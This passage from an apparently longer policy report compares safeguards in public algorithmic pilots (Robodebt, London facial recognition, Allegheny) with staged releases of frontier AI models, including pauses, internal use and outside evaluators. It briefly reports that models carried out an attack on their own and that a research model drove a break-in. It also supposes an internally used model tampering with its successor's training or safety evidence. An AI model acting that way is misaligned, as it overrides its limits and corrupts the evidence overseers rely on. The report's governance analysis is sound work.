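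The clearest case of a company holding back a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards and acknowledged that its stronger requirements for evidence slow releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The commitment held despite competitive pressure, since OpenAI gave up a flagship launch while Google and Anthropic were releasing competing models. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

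Anthropic slowed down too, despite having dropped its promise. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). Its shares rose on the news that day (Nolan).

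These pauses weaken the claim that a company cannot stop unless others do. But they lasted days or weeks, and each company chose when to start and can choose when to resume, so they provide little evidence about a year-long pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes laws that would slow the most advanced work.

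### Models in use before any release

Staff may use a model widely before anyone outside the company can try it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage and requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
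| Staff use | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious use |

Staff use can be more dangerous than public use in some respects. A model with access to source code and company systems could damage them directly. It could also influence how the company trains its successor, or tamper with evidence about that successor's safety. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that some kinds of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models are more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use.

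Staff use can also work as a real trial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. But a company cannot always contain the harm from its own trials. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safeguard that began at public release would never have applied to it.

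Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Employees may have been using the model for some time before that determination, so outsiders can learn of the model late.

### Disputes over whether companies kept their promises

If a company can call a public launch an experiment, it can postpone any duty that starts at release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published a short safety document only in mid-April, so for about three weeks people were using a model whose test results they could not read. Critics argued that this broke Google's promises of transparency. Google replied that the first version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

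The dispute about OpenAI concerns its duty to halt development at the Critical level. In July 2026, experts told Fortune that the company might already have reached that level, since its models had carried out a sophisticated attack on their own. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If the experts were right, the duty to halt began before OpenAI had announced any pause. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether it had reached the Critical level.

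Anthropic's main difficulty is judging how much AI is speeding up AI research. One way to cross its threshold is for automation to double the pace of progress. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

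On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold according to a document dated the day before. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. But the compulsory outside review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so the announcement may not have triggered it.

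Both companies have started giving outside evaluators closer access. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its "pilot" assessors and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Amodei wants a law to require such evaluators. Until such a law exists, access depends largely on the companies' continued agreement.

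## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to staged release

The table compares the nine cases across six kinds of safeguard. "None" means the record contains no safeguard of that kind. "On paper" means the wording survived but there is little evidence of what staff did. The developers' promises to pause appear under scope limits because they restrict whether a company may keep building or releasing a model.

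| Case | Scope limit | Human review | Evaluation | Disclosure | End date | Body able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London facial recognition | Dropped | Kept | Weakened | Kept online, weakened in the street | None | Never worked, in part |
| French video surveillance | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Kept on paper |
| Robodebt | Dropped | Dropped | Never worked | Never worked | None | None |
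| Universal Credit advances | None | Kept | Kept | Weakened | None | None |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Kept | Kept on paper | Kept | Kept | None | Kept |
| Chicago's list | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened | None | None | None |
| Allegheny screening tool | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | None | None |
| Limited frontier releases | From kept to dropped, depending on the model | None | Kept | Kept | None | None |
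| Frontier testing promises | Weakened at Anthropic, replaced by an equivalent at OpenAI | None | Weakened at Anthropic, partly dropped at OpenAI | Kept | None | None |

Scope limits usually didn't survive once a system went into routine use. Three cases kept theirs in full, but two of these, France and Amsterdam, never got past the trial stage. Of the four public systems that had a scope limit and went into routine use, only Allegheny's kept it. Evaluation fell short in five of the nine cases, often because the results came too late to affect the decision. Only France had an end date, and Amsterdam was the only case where a named decision-maker halted a trial because of its results.

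### Whether human review survives only in name

The cases support fairly well the idea that scope limits loosen more than other safeguards, but not the idea that human review survives only in name. One might expect both, because a wider purpose brings visible benefits and a rule that a person decides is easy to keep on paper. London comes closest to fitting both, since police extended watchlists from violent offences to theft while officers still decided on each stop, but the officers' review there is real.

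Robodebt and Chicago lost human review altogether, while reviewers at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and in Allegheny County still made a difference, so none of the four is a case of review that continued but had no effect. The department's caseworkers found fraud much more often among flagged requests than in a random sample, and Allegheny's screeners caught many scores that were too low. These records may somewhat overstate how well human review worked, because a check that staff perform without thinking is harder to detect from documents than one an agency has abolished.

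Research on human oversight is more pessimistic. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the discretion of staff, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green finds two flaws in them:

- Most evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. They follow wrong recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of a model's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.
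- The promise of review makes agencies more willing to adopt poor algorithms, and lets their leaders blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

DWP gave the kind of false reassurance Green describes when it cited caseworkers' decisions as a reason not to worry about unequal referrals. Evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms effectively is more mixed. Green points to the London trials, where officers believed about three times as many matches as proved correct, but acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors.

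Newer studies mostly support Green. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes similar deference in hiring. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

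The cases in which review worked had features that many experiments lack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people judged pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and the people who saw it anchored on it. Allegheny's screeners could open the original records, and many had made such decisions before the tool existed. DWP's caseworkers never see the score, so they cannot anchor on it. This suggests that review works better when reviewers have their own evidence and form a view without seeing the model's answer. Green also thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

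Green advises improving or abandoning an algorithm that needs frequent correction. London's experience supports this, because better software probably did more than careful officers to reduce mistaken stops.

### The arithmetic of review

Even a good reviewer needs time. The number of reviewers an office needs is:

staff = cases × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works

Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications a day during a pilot, and its software flags 8 percent of them for review. A proper review takes 20 minutes, and each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for reviews, so the office needs 1,000 × 0.08 × 20 ÷ 400 = 4 reviewers. The table shows what happens when volume rises tenfold.

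| | Pilot | Ten times the volume, full staffing | Ten times the volume, twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged applications a day | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| Reviewers | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| Minutes available per review | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The office could truthfully announce that it had doubled its review team, yet each case would get a fifth of the time. If the eight reviewers still spent 20 minutes on each case, they would finish 160 a day and leave 640 unreviewed, creating a backlog of 12,800 after 20 working days. The office could instead raise the software's threshold until it flagged only 1.6 percent of applications. Reviewers would then have 20 minutes per case again, but more problem cases would get through.

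An office can also end up with too few reviewers if it underestimates the share of applications the software will flag. If it plans for 8 percent and the software flags 12 percent of live applications, full staffing requires 60 reviewers instead of 40. Amsterdam's model flagged far more live applications than the city had planned for, so a pilot should measure the share flagged before anyone sets a staffing budget.

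The formula also helps explain why review lasted in some places but not others. In London, each deployment has its own officers, so alerts per team barely rose as the police used the cameras more often. Under Robodebt, reviews increased far faster than investigators did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on AI-generated material in fields with open submission, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

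Agencies may not notice when this happens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which reviewers trust the system too much, tire of repeated approval requests and eventually lose the skills to check its work. The problem can exist long before a visible failure, so an agency should monitor how long reviewers spend on each case instead of waiting for complaints.

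*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Some of these remedies require more staff. If each reviewer in the example spent a quarter of the day on other work, the fully staffed office would need 54 people instead of 40.

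### Why conditions lapse

Savings targets did the most obvious damage in Australia, where the government had counted on the money before the pilot could show how many debts were real. DWP's model has saved too little for the budget to depend on it in the same way, which may have made it easier to keep caseworkers involved.

Habituation affects legislators as well as reviewers. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), by Markus Naarttijärvi, describes this in Swedish surveillance law. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping only against foreigners it considered terrorists but could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, official committees rejected any wider use. When the government extended preventive surveillance in 2007, it cited the old law as a precedent. London's police have similarly expanded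 facial recognition in small steps.

Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from "safeguard rollbacks", in which a system keeps its purpose but loses its protections. Rollbacks often happen because officials blame the safeguards for disappointing results. London is mainly a case of function creep, Robodebt is a rollback, and Chicago's list shows both. The distinction is useful because Robodebt still served its original purpose of recovering overpayments, so a regulator who checked only for a change of purpose would have found nothing wrong.

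Koops and Kornweitz disagree about how far function creep can be prevented. Koops relates it to ratchet effects, in which changes are easier to make than to undo, and recommends regular checks at which operators justify any change of use. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, replies that creep is the normal way algorithmic systems work, because their makers build them to be repurposed, and that treating it as an exception gives a false impression of control. London and Chicago partly support Kornweitz. But French operators respected their limits, and Allegheny has apparently confined its score to call screening since 2016. Rules and the people who enforce them therefore still affect whether operators repurpose software, however easy that may be.

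Someone must also remain responsible for a condition after the pilot team disbands. None of the nine records shows conditions lapsing because a team broke up, but Chicago comes close, because outsiders paid for the model and held the algorithm. In London, the five conditions came from a panel that could only advise. In Allegheny, responsibility was clear because the human services department has run the tool throughout.

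Late evaluation and frequent changes to a system make each other worse, as they did in Chicago. Robodebt expanded without any proper evaluation and had nearly all the other problems, so it is hard to tell which problem mattered most.

### Devices that make conditions last

An end date requires those who want to continue to act, as it did in France. It is less effective if a weak result leads only to another trial, so it works best with a stopping rule.

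A stopping rule states in advance which result will end the trial. Amsterdam had criteria but did not attach numbers to them. A complete rule would name the measure, the limit, the smallest sample that counts and the person who decides. A city might agree to stop if a model wrongly flags one group at least 25 percent more often than another, after enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. The number will always be somewhat arbitrary, but people can debate it more honestly before they know which side it will favour.

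A limit tied to volume would protect human review directly. Rearranging the staffing formula gives the most cases an office can accept:

maximum cases = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ (share flagged × minimum minutes per review)

With eight reviewers, the invented office can handle 8 × 400 ÷ (0.08 × 20) = 2,000 applications a day, so doubling the staff justifies doubling the volume. Chicago began with a crude volume limit of about 20 names per police district, but the police could lift it themselves. A limit in a contract or a law would be harder to remove. An agency could still get around it by allowing less time per review, so the rule also has to set a minimum review time.

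Statutory duties last longer than promises because changing them usually requires an open vote. Sweden's parliament nevertheless loosened its surveillance rules several times, and Robodebt ran for years without a lawful basis because nobody enforced the law in time. An outside body with the power to stop a system can provide that enforcement, but only if it also has the power to get accurate information. In the Robodebt case, officials gave Australia's Ombudsman a false explanation of the scheme.

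Green would require agencies to publish a justification before adopting an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight works. They would then need public approval. This might well have stopped Robodebt, because its planners would have had to defend averaging openly. But the initial approval can't cover later changes, so agencies would need to seek approval again when they change the model, its purpose or the number of people it affects.

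### The EU's rules on real-world tests

The EU AI Act combines several of these devices for high-risk systems that companies test before putting them on the market. As well as the approved plan and the time limit, Article 60 requires:

- informed consent, which people may withdraw at any time without giving a reason
- overseers with the necessary training, capacity and authority
- outputs that staff can effectively reverse or disregard
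- reports of serious incidents, and suspension of the test if the company cannot immediately reduce the harm
- a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends early.

Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on its subjects, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. Read literally, this would rule out trials like London's, in which officers stopped and arrested people. Amsterdam's pilot did not involve policing, so a repeat would probably need each applicant's consent. That would protect applicants better, but the results might be less representative if those who agreed differed from those who refused.

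The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The extension applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

The same law postponed most duties for high-risk systems in ordinary use. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas such as policing and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. So for 16 months, a welfare system has to meet the Act's conditions during a pre-market test but does not have to meet most of its high-risk duties at full scale.

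A system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency could therefore put a model into service in late 2027 and avoid most of the high-risk duties until August 2030. Data protection law and the Act's bans would still apply.

### What carries over to frontier models

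Article 60 covers high-risk systems, so it usually won't apply to the limited release of a general-purpose model. Several lessons from public pilots still apply to such releases.

A developer should decide what will replace an access limit before lifting it. Anthropic did this with the filters on Fable 5. A developer should also compare each new version with both the first version and the previous one, because small increases can add up, as they did with GPT-2 and London's watchlists.

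The staffing formula also carries over, though the scarce people may not work for the developer. With Mythos Preview, they were the volunteers who had to patch the flaws it found. Anthropic could have tied wider access to the share of flaws patched, just as a welfare office could tie its volume to the number of reviewers. Slow maintainers might then have delayed a useful product for months, so the rule would also need a date by which access would widen regardless.

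Developers also need someone outside the company to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In Amsterdam an elected politician overruled the project team, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make the equivalent judgement themselves.

The comparison is weaker because public pilots mostly test whether the operator will harm people, while limits on frontier models are mainly meant to stop outsiders from misusing them. The people in a public pilot also often resemble those the full system will affect, but trusted customers in a preview are unlikely to resemble the people who would misuse the model. A preview without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a public release is safe, and hiring people to attack the model can fill only part of the gap.

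Frontier models also change too fast for long evaluations. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with a new version after about three months, while it took 18 months to find out whether Chicago's risk scores were right. An end date for one model would achieve little if a successor without the same conditions came out before that date. Developers could instead apply conditions to every model that reaches a certain level of ability, and repeat short tests on each version.

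AI developers also face competition that London's police do not. A developer that waits a year may lose customers and influence, and a rival with weaker safeguards may release a similar model anyway. This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker excuse for a company to abandon its own, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed.

A person also can't examine every answer before a user acts on it, as a caseworker can with a flagged application. Developers have to rely on automated filters and look at suspicious accounts afterwards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, supervising a system as a whole can handle more activity than checking each decision, but supervisors notice harm to individuals late.

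A developer that hosts a model on its own servers has one advantage over a public agency, because it can record how people use the model, change its filters for everyone at once and switch it off. Anthropic cut off all users of Fable 5 when the US government restricted the model. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, will still be receiving compensation in 2028, nine years after the government ended the practice. Switching off a model stops further use, but it does not undo harm that users have already done with it, and it can disrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on it.

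Published weights remove that advantage, because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the filters. The developer must therefore meet any condition that matters before publication, and needs stronger evidence than for a hosted release because it cannot correct a mistake later. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, and publish the weights only if the model passes a fixed test. Some risk would remain, because people can retrain a downloaded model in ways that the hosted trial did not cover.
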